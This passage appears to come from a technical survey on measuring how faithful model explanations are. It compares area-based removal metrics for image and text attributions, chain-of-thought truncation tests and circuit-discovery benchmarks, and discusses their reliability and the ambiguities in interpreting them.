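The measure of agreement is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the images agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often call values below 0.65 unreliable. The values for the four attribution methods were far below this threshold, whether the removed pixels were replaced with average or random colours.

| Score | Average colour | Random colours |
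|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation between a pixel's attribution and its effect when removed alone | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Adding the edge detector, which ranked low on most images, raised the first figure to 0.48, the highest in the study.

The usual threshold for α is strict. With two methods and many images, α equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which the better method wins. The better method therefore wins on 90% of images when α is 0.65, and on 80% when α is 0.37. This conversion is only a rough guide with four methods, but it shows that a score can fall below the threshold and still be very informative.

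The average score can be precise even when α is low. Tomsett and colleagues used so many images that the 95% confidence intervals around the average scores are barely visible in their plots. A published average may therefore correctly show which method does better overall on a dataset, but still be a poor guide to which explanation to trust for a new image.

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* treats a score as ideal if it ranks methods the same way on every image. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) changes the classifier's training to make the rankings more consistent. The ideal of consistent rankings assumes that the best method is the same for every image. If one method is better for birds and another for cars, as in the earlier example, an accurate score will have a low α.

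Tomsett and colleagues count it as another sign of reliability if different methods score well on the same images. For most-relevant-first AOPC, the average correlation between the methods' scores was 0.47 to 0.67, depending on how many pixels were removed and what replaced them. But the scores could correlate just because some images lose their class easily, whichever pixels are removed. In support of this, images with a large drop when the most relevant pixels were removed first also tended to have a large drop when the least relevant were removed first, with correlations from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. Better explanations can't account for this, because they would produce a large drop in the first test and a small one in the second.

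Changing the removal order also reversed the overall ranking of the methods. With average-colour replacement, gradient times input did best when the most relevant pixels were removed first and worst when the least relevant were removed first. The edge detector was one of the two best methods when the least relevant pixels were removed first. It ranks flat areas such as sky lowest, and painting a flat area with the average colour removes little. An edge detector can do well without any information about the network because a removal test scores a ranking regardless of where it came from, and flat areas may matter little to this network.

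Two flaws in the test probably contributed to the reversal. Painting the pixels along an edge in one colour changes the contrast but leaves the edge visible, so maps that mark edges do worse than they should when the most relevant pixels are removed first. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so its confidence could hardly rise when counter-evidence was removed. On the 1,600 images with confidence of 0.8 or less, the methods that give negative scores did beat a random order in the least-relevant-first test.

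### From one network or dataset to another

The experiments on CIFAR-10 used a single network. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), Duan, Li and colleagues tested eight attribution methods in 26 cases, each combining one of six networks, one of four image collections and one of the two removal orders. They ranked the methods in each case by the area under a curve of the network's accuracy, and counted a rank correlation above 0.8 between two cases as strong.

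| What differs between the two cases | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Image collection | 5 of 18 |
| Removal order | 0 of 9 |

Guided backpropagation ranked among the better methods for a VGG-19 network on ImageNet but third from last for the same architecture on photographs of food. Filling in removed pixels from their neighbours, as in ROAD, didn't make the rankings more consistent. Across four cases that differed in network, dataset or removal order, no two rankings were strongly correlated. However, the rankings hardly changed over the second half of a single training run.

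Duan and colleagues respond by combining all 26 rankings into one leaderboard. For each pair of methods, they convert the share of cases that one of them wins into log-odds, then choose scores for the methods so that the differences between scores fit these log-odds. Gradient times input comes first with 2.32 and integrated gradients second with 2.07. A lead of 0.25 corresponds to winning about 56% of cases, so the top two are nearly tied, whereas deconvolution, at −3.97, is clearly last. The leaderboard is a reasonable starting point for someone with a new network. But if the best method depends on the network, averaging over 26 cases discards the information they need most.

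Which of two closely related methods scores better can also depend on the dataset. In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, which builds on it and takes much more computation. DeepSHAP scored better on 60 to 80% of ImageNet images by most metrics, but on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT scored better on most images by almost every metric. Gevaert and colleagues recommend running the tests again for each new use instead of relying on published benchmarks.

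### Agreement with other metrics

If several metrics measure faithfulness, they should give good scores to the same explanations. Gevaert and colleagues computed deletion and insertion areas and a range of other metrics on 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets. The other metrics included infidelity, which measures how accurately the attributions predict changes in the output, and sensitivity-n, which hides random sets of n pixels and correlates the drop in output with the pixels' total attribution. Most pairs of different metrics had low correlations. Versions of the same metric that differed only in the replacement value had correlations from 0.54 to 0.92 on ImageNet. Tomsett and colleagues had also found low correlations between metrics on CIFAR-10, where AOPC and the test that removes one pixel at a time had a correlation of 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution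 method.

The studies disagree about whether the two removal orders give consistent results. Gevaert and colleagues found strong negative correlations between the scores from the two orders. Because they define the scores so that a low value is good in one order and a high value is good in the other, these correlations mean that the orders agree, and they suggest that evaluators could save time by running only one. Duan and colleagues never found a strong correlation between the orders, and Tomsett and colleagues found a reversal. The three studies recorded different outputs (logits, accuracy and probabilities, respectively) on different networks, so the cause of the disagreement is hard to identify. Until it is known, dropping one of the orders seems unwise.

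Low correlations between metrics don't show which metric is wrong, or whether any is. Two bad metrics can also agree because they share a flaw, such as sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs. Agreement is therefore most informative between metrics that work in very different ways, but those metrics also agree the least.

### Real attributions against random ones

A score should at least rate a real attribution above random numbers. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, tested this on three collections of texts. For each collection and each of two models, they drew 8,000 pairs, each with an attribution from a method such as LIME or integrated gradients and a random one for the same text. They counted how often each metric gave the real attribution the better score. The percentages below are averages over the three collections.

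| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Average runs of the model per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (does the output rise with importance as words are added?) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of importance with the effect of removing each word | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the prediction changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
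| Whether removing the top word changes the prediction | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, both averaged over DeYoung and colleagues' five cuts, did best and needed few runs of the model. This is the strongest evidence for choosing an area score over other scores for text. The last row understates how well its score does, because removing one word rarely changes the prediction, so most pairs are ties, and ties count as failures.

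With a success rate of 76%, comprehensiveness scores random numbers at least as highly as a real attribution on about one text in four. In some of these cases, the real attribution may be no more faithful than the random numbers. Chan and colleagues assume that real attributions are nearly always more faithful than random ones, but their set includes the plain gradient, which did worse than a random order in Hama and colleagues' test on house prices. If a fifth of the real attributions were no better than random, the metric would be right on about half of those and would need to be right on 82.5% of the rest to reach 76% overall. Averaging over texts also makes the comparison much more reliable. At 76% per text, a real method would score higher than random numbers on most of 25 independent texts more than 99% of the time.

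Zhao and Aletras's similar count, described earlier, was below 40% for both scores. They used different formulas, datasets and attribution methods, so the 76% may not hold elsewhere.

Telling real attributions from random ones is also easier than telling two real ones apart. Chan and colleagues ranked four real attributions for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" by two of the metrics. By sufficiency, word omission, which removes each word in turn and records the change, came first and LIME came last. The two swapped places when the metric was the share of words needed to change the prediction.

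### Planted answers

Researchers can better judge whether an explanation is faithful by building a task in which they know what the model must use. In Zhou and Shah's experiment, described earlier, a search that scored much better than LIME on area was usually little or no better at finding the planted clues.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, planted features in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. In one version they stamped each photograph with its class number. In another they divided each photograph into seven regions and encoded the class number in binary with stripes, so class 40, or 0101000, had stripes in two regions. They also wrote a dummy attribution method for each version, which simply marked the places where they knew the planted features could be. Each dummy did well on its own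 version and badly on the other.

When Li and colleagues ran ROAD on the stamped photographs, the dummy that marked the stamps beat every real method in the comparison. On ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs, the same dummy came last. They conclude that results on planted data can mislead, because anyone who knows what the clues look like can design a method to find them. That is a fair warning about using planted data to choose an attribution method, but the result is encouraging evidence for the removal test, because the dummy scored well only when the photographs contained stamps that the classifier had good reason to use.

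Gevaert and colleagues used a different kind of planted answer, a small adversarial patch designed to change the network's prediction. They pasted it onto photographs and measured how well the top-ranked pixels overlapped with it. Methods that produce coarse heatmaps tended to do best. These results were roughly the opposite of those from most-relevant-first deletion, which would count against the area if the patch exactly matched the pixels the network relied on. But a few pixels of the patch may be enough to change the prediction, and a method that marked only those would get a poor overlap and a good deletion area. Adversarial patches also have strong contrasts, so a method that merely finds high-contrast regions could get a good overlap. Gevaert and colleagues say that their explanation for the conflict needs further testing.

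Planted answers are also limited more generally, because a clue that fully determines the label produces an unusually simple model, with little of the interaction that makes real rankings hard to judge. Tomsett and colleagues first tried artificial images with known answers, but gave them up and turned to reliability because the very simple models they had to use gave results unlike those from more complex ones.

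### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, change the test so that the altered images are familiar to the network. They divide each image into 16 patches, delete each patch on its own, and record how far the logit falls. They then compute the rank correlation between these 16 drops and the total attribution in each patch. The score is the average correlation over ImageNet's evaluation images, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

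Beforehand, they train the network a little further on ImageNet with one random patch blanked out in half of the photographs. The blank's position is unrelated to the class, so it can't reveal the class as the masks in ROAR can. The extra training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on intact photographs only slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%. When they deleted the most damaging patch from each photograph, accuracy was 41.9% before the extra training and 54.0% after it. About a third of the original fall therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with blank patches, even though each patch covered only a sixteenth of the image.

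The single-deletion score is stable. Its rankings of methods correlated at 0.96 or more when random values or a blurred image replaced the blank, and at 0.996 or more between training runs. However, it ranks methods differently from the usual deletion test. On ResNet-50, the deletion test gave better scores to absolute attribution values than to signed ones, and ranked Grad-CAM and its relatives highly. The single-deletion score was better with signed values for the better methods, and a version of integrated gradients scored best among methods that work on any network. Integrated gradients also led in FunnyBirds, a test with artificial birds in which evaluators delete a beak or a wing from images that the network was trained to handle.

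Unfamiliar images can't explain all of this difference. Hesse and colleagues also ran a version of the deletion test in which they recomputed the attribution after each removal instead of keeping the original ranking. Signed versions of integrated gradients and gradient times input then performed best, although the images were as unfamiliar as before. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the sign of an attribution matters most while the image is still close to the one it was computed for, and that its size matters more once most of the image is gone. If so, the area under the ordinary curve partly measures how well an explanation applies to images very different from the one it was meant to explain.

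The single-deletion score has a serious weakness of its own. In the earlier model that outputs 1 if feature A or feature B is present, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both appear unimportant on this test. A deletion curve, by contrast, falls to zero once both are gone. The highest score in the study, 0.797, went to BagNet-33, where deleting one patch at a time should work well because the network adds up evidence from small patches. On ResNet-50, none of the methods that work on all networks scored above 0.25. This could mean that the attributions are poor, or that the effect of a patch depends heavily on the other patches and on how the network uses them.

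### Usefulness to people

Another possible check is whether explanations with better areas help people more. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, propose a way to measure how much explanations help. They show participants images with a classifier's predictions and explanations, then test how accurately the participants can predict the classifier's output. The explanation's usefulness is this accuracy divided by that of a baseline group.

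Jacovi and Goldberg reject user performance as a test of faithfulness, even for systems meant to help users. They call the two unrelated, which seems too strong here because participants have to predict the model's output, not the correct answer. An explanation that misrepresents the model should usually make this harder. But a perfectly faithful heatmap may be useless if the model relies on thousands of scattered pixels that no person could keep track of. If a method has an excellent area but doesn't help participants, that is therefore a reason not to show its heatmaps to users, but only weak evidence that the area is a bad measure of faithfulness.

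*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) likewise warns that a good score on a proxy doesn't guarantee success in practice. It proposes an intermediate step in which an algorithm stands in for the user. For instance, a program could use each explanation to look for a spurious feature, and researchers could check whether it finds the feature more often with explanations that have better areas. This is cheaper than recruiting people for every new model and avoids some of the noise in human studies. The result applies only to the simulated task, but most studies with real people are also limited to the task they test.

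### A shared requirement with open choices

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement arises because the metrics measure different things, although the usual response is to look for a better metric. They describe each metric by three choices: the comparisons (the altered inputs that the evaluator tests), the assessment (what counts as a good response from the model), and the aggregation (how the assessments become one number). For AOPC, the comparisons are inputs without the top-ranked features, at a series of cut-offs, the assessment is the drop in output, and the aggregation is the mean. The insertion area instead uses inputs that contain only the top-ranked features and assesses the output itself. Infidelity compares the original input with any chosen set of altered versions and assesses the squared error of the attribution's prediction.

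They prove that three common metrics can reverse one another's rankings, using a model with four features. It has the following outputs.

| Features present | all | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | one or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

The next table gives scores for three attributions of the full input. Infidelity is based on removing each feature on its own, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the top two features. The last two columns show the mean drop during most-relevant-first deletion and the mean output during insertion, each over four steps.

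| Attributions of features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Deletion (high is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 | 16.5 | 10 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 14.5 | 11.5 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 | 15.25 | 10.75 |

Each of the first three metrics ranks a different attribution first. The two areas rank the attributions in opposite orders, and the deletion area also disagrees with comprehensiveness at a single cut-off. Removing feature 1 alone reduces the output more than removing any other single feature, but keeping only features 1 and 2 preserves almost none of it. An explanation that ranks feature 1 first therefore correctly identifies the most damaging single removal, but not which features would be enough to preserve the output.

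More data could not settle this case, because the scores are exact. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified. Everyone agrees that the explanation must be accurate about the model, but people can read the same list of numbers as several different claims. An evaluator has to decide which claim to test before "accurate" has a definite meaning.

They contrast this with two other accounts. The first is that researchers have rival conceptions of faithfulness, and some would require an explanation to match the model's internal computation while others look only at its behaviour. The second is that all the metrics are imperfect indicators of the same quantity and disagree because of measurement error. They point out, against the second account, that their scheme exactly reproduces the ranking of each of eight metrics, so the metrics differ in what they define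 and not in how accurately they compute it.

This argument is convincing for the metrics they chose, but weaker against the idea of rival conceptions. Their scheme admits only metrics that depend on the model's outputs, which excludes metrics based on its internal computation, so they limit their conclusion to behavioural measures. A metric with an exact formula can also be a poor indicator of something else, so someone who believes in a single underlying faithfulness can accept that AOPC and infidelity are different quantities and still ask which tracks it better.

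If the choices are open, they need a justification other than the metric, and Shanklin and colleagues look to how the explanation will be used. Their example is a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons given in loan-rejection notices. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in scores among the factors. Official guidance lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method, and the notice should show applicants where they fell short. Both support a reference close to the approval threshold, but the bank researchers' illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

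Knowing how an explanation will be used doesn't settle how to treat interactions between factors. Shapley values avoid counting a joint effect twice, but they can leave out the factor that would lower the applicant's risk score the most if corrected alone. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can miss joint effects. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. The framework narrows the choice of metric, but evaluators still have to decide how to treat interactions and defend that decision. They should decide before they see the scores, since otherwise they could use "it suits our use" to justify whichever metric favours their method.

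### Which disagreements are errors

Measurement error fits some of the findings better. Tomsett and colleagues were measuring nearly the same thing when they switched from average colours to random ones, yet α for most-relevant-first AOPC fell from 0.37 to 0.13. If the aim is to measure how much information a patch contained, the third of the accuracy loss that disappeared after Hesse and colleagues' extra training is also error. Gevaert and colleagues reduced another kind of error in the sensitivity-n test by hiding random segments of an image instead of random pixels, which made repeated measurements on large images vary much less.

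Other disagreements would remain even in a perfect experiment. Deletion and insertion test different claims, as the four-feature model shows, and so do deleting one patch and deleting nearly all of them. When features interact, better replacement values won't make these rankings agree, and averaging them doesn't test either claim.

The rankings may change between networks and datasets because an attribution method is more faithful for one network than for another. Duan and colleagues applied the same kind of test in every case, so the changes may not come from a difference in the question. The rankings barely changed between later stages of the same training run, which is weak evidence that noise isn't the main cause. Repeating the comparison on several copies of each network, trained from different random starting points, would help to separate real differences from noise. If the rankings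 agreed across copies of one architecture but differed between architectures, the differences would probably reflect real features of the networks or of how the test affects them.

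## The same score for written reasoning and model circuits

Researchers also compute area scores after removing things other than input features. Cutting short the step-by-step reasoning that language models often write before answering tests whether the answer depends on that reasoning. Disabling connections between a network's components tests whether a small set of them, called a circuit, is enough to carry out a task. The area is calculated in almost the same way, but a high or low score means something different in each case.

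### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the truncation test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a 175-billion-parameter model answer multiple-choice questions from eight datasets and collected 100 samples of its reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences each. They then gave the model none of a sample's reasoning, then its first sentence, then its first two, and so on. Each time, they asked for an answer straight away and checked whether it matched the answer after the full reasoning.

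The curve plots the share of matching answers against the share of the text shown, and it ends at 100%. Suppose the answers for four-sentence texts match 40, 50, 60, 80 and 100% of the time when zero, one, two, three and four sentences are shown. The area under the curve, computed with trapezoids, is 0.65, and the area over it is 0.35. A large area over the curve means that the answer often changes when part of the reasoning is missing.

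Lanham and colleagues compute an area for each length of text and average these areas, weighting each length by its share of the samples. If 30% of the texts have three sentences and an area of 0.20, and the other 70% have six sentences and an area of 0.50, the average is 0.41. With the proportions reversed it is 0.29, although the area for each length is the same. Two models can therefore get different averages just because one writes longer texts.

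Measuring position in tokens would cause a worse problem. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) tracks the accuracy of two reasoning models on the texts that are still unfinished at each length. Average accuracy falls between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, even though accuracy on the texts that stay unfinished throughout this range rises by 8.5 points for the smaller model and 20.0 for the larger. The average falls because the texts that finish early, which are mostly correct, drop out of it. When position is a share of each text, as in the truncation test, every text contributes to every point on the curve.

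In a second test, another language model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the original model continues from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the model worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. If the model had picked 7.2%, its answer would have counted as unaffected, even though it had followed the mistake.

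The areas varied widely between datasets:

| Dataset | Area, truncation | Area, added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
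| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

These numbers are mainly of historical interest because the model is from 2023 and wrote only a few sentences per question. Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, using only the start of the curve, where the model sees no reasoning. On seven of the eight datasets, removing the reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the one with 175 billion. They concluded that larger models give less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

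### What a low area can mean

The area of 0.02 on ARC Easy could mean that the model doesn't use its written reasoning because its answer is already fixed, or that it uses the reasoning but could reach the same answer without it. Truncation can't distinguish these cases, just as deleting feature A can't show whether a model uses A when feature B alone would produce the same output. The start of the curve also limits the score, as in a deletion test. If 95% of answers match with no reasoning and the share never falls below that, the area can't exceed 0.05.

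Lanham and colleagues' own results support the second explanation. On addition problems, models changed their answers more often when there were more numbers to add. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) finds that the measure based on the start of the curve, once normalised, correlates strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74). Faithfulness may therefore appear to fall with model size mostly because the questions are easier for larger models.

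Adding mistakes to the reasoning helps a little, because a model that ignores its reasoning will keep its answer. But a model that reads the reasoning carefully and corrects the mistake does too.

A high area is ambiguous too. LogiQA has the second-highest area, although reasoning improves accuracy by only one point. Lanham and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning can be faithful without improving performance. It could also mean that the model was unsure, so that almost any change to the text led it to pick another option. A useful control would be to measure how often two separately written texts for the same question lead to the same answer. Lanham and colleagues plot this for a test in which they paraphrase the reasoning, but not for truncation.

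One way round the problem of easy questions is to avoid them. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, chose three tasks on which the model Qwen3-4B was right less than 20% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it. Their necessity score compares the probability p of the model's answer after its reasoning with the probability q of the same answer without any:

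necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q).

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the score is 0.91, and if p and q are equal, it is 0. To validate their set of metrics, they trained models to reason badly. One model learned to write reasoning for questions that already included the correct answer, and they report that the metrics identified it. This is good evidence that necessity detects reasoning the model doesn't need. It doesn't establish that the score can distinguish unneeded reasoning from reasoning the model ignores, because that model didn't need its reasoning.

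Looking inside the model can help separate the two. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tries to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it writes anything. This worked considerably less well for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, than for ordinary instruction-tuned models on all but one dataset. Pushing that activity towards a different answer also had a negligible effect on GPT-OSS 20B's final answer. The paper's hypothesis is that reasoning models work out most of the answer in the text itself.

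### Long reasoning in current models

Reasoning models write far more than four sentences, and much of the text comes after they have reached the answer. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) truncated texts that averaged 2,391 tokens. The models kept over 90% of their correct answers with the first 75% of the text, about three-quarters with the first half, and nearly half with the first quarter. This implies an area over the curve of roughly 0.3 for those answers.

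A model can answer early without ignoring the text, because the text may already contain the answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They plot accuracy against the share of the text shown and take the area under the curve, so a high area means correct answers come early. A second score gives less weight to correct answers at cut-offs where the answer has often already appeared in the text. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 working in English, the two scores were 0.75 and 0.53 on school-level problems, and 0.18 and 0.06 on competition problems. About two-thirds of the area on competition problems therefore came from cases where the model could have copied its answer.

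Both scores use accuracy where Lanham and colleagues used matching answers, which makes wrong answers hard to interpret. In Swahili, the same model's area on the school-level problems was only 0.38. Liu, Zhao and colleagues infer that models depend more on their written reasoning in such languages. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) instead measures how far accuracy drops when part of the reasoning is missing or wrong. Models from the same family showed little drop in Swahili, which suggests that they depend less on their reasoning there. The paper attributes the small drop largely to accuracy that was already low. Low accuracy could also explain the area of 0.38, since a model that gets few problems right has low accuracy at every cut-off and therefore a small area under the curve. Counting matching answers would avoid both problems.

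### A fixed order and a relative axis

Unlike input features, the sentences of written reasoning come in a fixed order, so there is no ranking to evaluate. The area depends on where in the text the answer becomes settled. It is 0.15 if the second of ten sentences decides the answer and 0.85 if the ninth does, even though the reasoning is equally decisive in both cases. Adding ten sentences of checking to the end of the first text would halve its area to 0.075.

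This matters for a recent attempt to improve the score through training. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write reasoning that other models can continue to the same answer. They call the method REMUL and combine it with separate training on correct answers. The table gives areas over the truncation curve for Qwen3-14B.

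| Benchmark | Before training | Trained only for correct answers | REMUL | Change in text length with REMUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 0.580 | 0.518 | 0.626 | −5.9% |
| ZebraLogicBench | 0.520 | 0.474 | 0.566 | −0.8% |
| MuSR | 0.332 | 0.317 | 0.325 | +2.6% |
| FOLIO | 0.284 | 0.247 | 0.332 | −8.0% |

Training only for correct answers lowered the area on all four benchmarks. This fits the concern that such training makes reasoning less faithful, but the model may also have learned to find answers sooner. Accuracy can't fully explain the changes in area, because REMUL raised both accuracy and area on three benchmarks. It did so even though it rewards reasoning from which other models can reach the answer early, which should, if anything, lower the area.

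Shorter texts could account for part of the rise. The only benchmark where the texts grew longer is also the only one where the area fell. If REMUL only trimmed text from the end, after the answer was settled, the area on BIG-Bench Extra Hard would rise to about 0.616, most of the way to 0.626. The same calculation explains about half of the rise on FOLIO and almost none of it on ZebraLogicBench. Sivakumaran and colleagues also find fewer phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on", which is consistent with less checking. Shorter, more direct reasoning may well be an improvement, but it isn't necessarily more faithful.

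Measuring each position separately avoids this dependence on length. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates the causal influence of steps along the text and finds that this influence typically becomes negligible after 70 to 85% of the length. An area score would combine this final stretch, where steps have little influence, with everything before it.

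Removing reasoning, like removing features, can give the model unfamiliar input. Truncation needs no replacement for the missing sentences, but the evaluator has to interrupt the model and make it answer, and any way of doing this can itself affect the answer. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), truncation lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 32.6%. That is below the 44.7% average without any retrieved documents, so lost reasoning is unlikely to be the only cause. The paper suggests that truncation left the model partway through a fixed output format, unable to reach the part where it gives its answer. Replacing the missing reasoning with filler text doesn't avoid the problem. When Lanham and colleagues used rows of dots, accuracy on two datasets fell slightly, possibly because the model had rarely seen such text.

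Tests of this general kind have not matched human judgement very well. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several metrics based on model behaviour with people's labels of faithful and unfaithful reasoning. When the model's answer was correct, the metrics had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. When the answer was wrong, no metric was detectably better than chance, and these cases included 69% of the unfaithful reasoning. The labels are also uncertain, because annotators can't observe the model's computation.

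### Two scores for circuits

For circuits, the evaluator removes connections inside the network. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods that score each connection's importance to a task. In one task, the model reads that Nick and John visit a car dealership and Nick offers a nail to someone, and it should continue with "John". The evaluator keeps the top-ranked connections and removes the others by giving them the values they have on a counterfactual input, such as the same sentence with Bob making the offer.

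Let m be the model's preference for the correct answer, measured as a difference between two logits. The faithfulness of a circuit is

f = (m of the circuit − m of the empty circuit) / (m of the full model − m of the empty circuit).

A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the correct answer exactly as strongly as the full model does, and a value of 0 means that it does no better than a circuit with no connections. Mueller and colleagues measure f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and compute two areas with trapezoids:

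- the circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f, and high is good
- the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best

CPR is thus an insertion area, except that f can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the correct answer. In CPR, a value above 1 at one circuit size can cancel a value below 1 at another, whereas both increase CMD. The next table illustrates this with four invented methods and a plain mean over four sizes.

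| Method | f at 25% | f at 50% | f at 75% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A and B have the same CPR, although only A matches the full model at every size. C has the best CPR because it exaggerates the model's preference. CMD correctly ranks A first but doesn't distinguish C's overshoot from D's undershoot. If the evaluator averages m over a dataset before computing f, a circuit that overshoots on half of the sentences and undershoots on the rest can also have a perfect CMD, because the errors cancel.

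Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that help the model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it, including what hurts performance. Only CMD fits the sense of faithfulness in which an explanation describes the model accurately.

### Small circuits, large weights

The horizontal axis is the share of connections, and the ten sizes are very unevenly spaced. The trapezoid rule gives the circuit with half of the connections a weight of 0.40 and the full model 0.25. All the circuits with 1% of the connections or fewer together get about 0.014. Small circuits, which are the ones a person could hope to understand, therefore have very little effect on the scores. Random circuits show the effect of this weighting. They score about 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD, the same as a method whose circuits did nothing until they included the whole model.

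Replacing values is easier to justify for circuits than for pixels, because each replaced connection takes a value that occurs on some input. The network may still not normally produce that combination of values from two inputs, and the choice of counterfactual partly defines the task. MIB accepts either a single ranking or a separate circuit for each size, so the best small circuit doesn't have to be part of the best large one.

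### Results on the benchmark

The table shows results for completing sentences like the one about Nick and John. The last column is for a small network that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, and it gives the AUROC for identifying the connections in that circuit.

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 | CMD, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
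| Random | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Replacing each connection in turn | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.82 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

The two EAP-IG methods use gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection. EAP-IG-inputs did best on average across the benchmark's tasks and models. Replacing each connection in turn measures the effects exactly, but this method did poorly on Qwen-2.5 and worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have used too few examples, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many connections are replaced together.

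Results on the known circuit only partly support the area scores. Information flow routes, which compares the outputs and inputs of components without intervening on them, found the known connections as well as EAP-IG-inputs did, although its area scores on the other networks were far worse. This is weak evidence against the area scores because the known circuit is in a much smaller network, but it's the only direct check in the benchmark.

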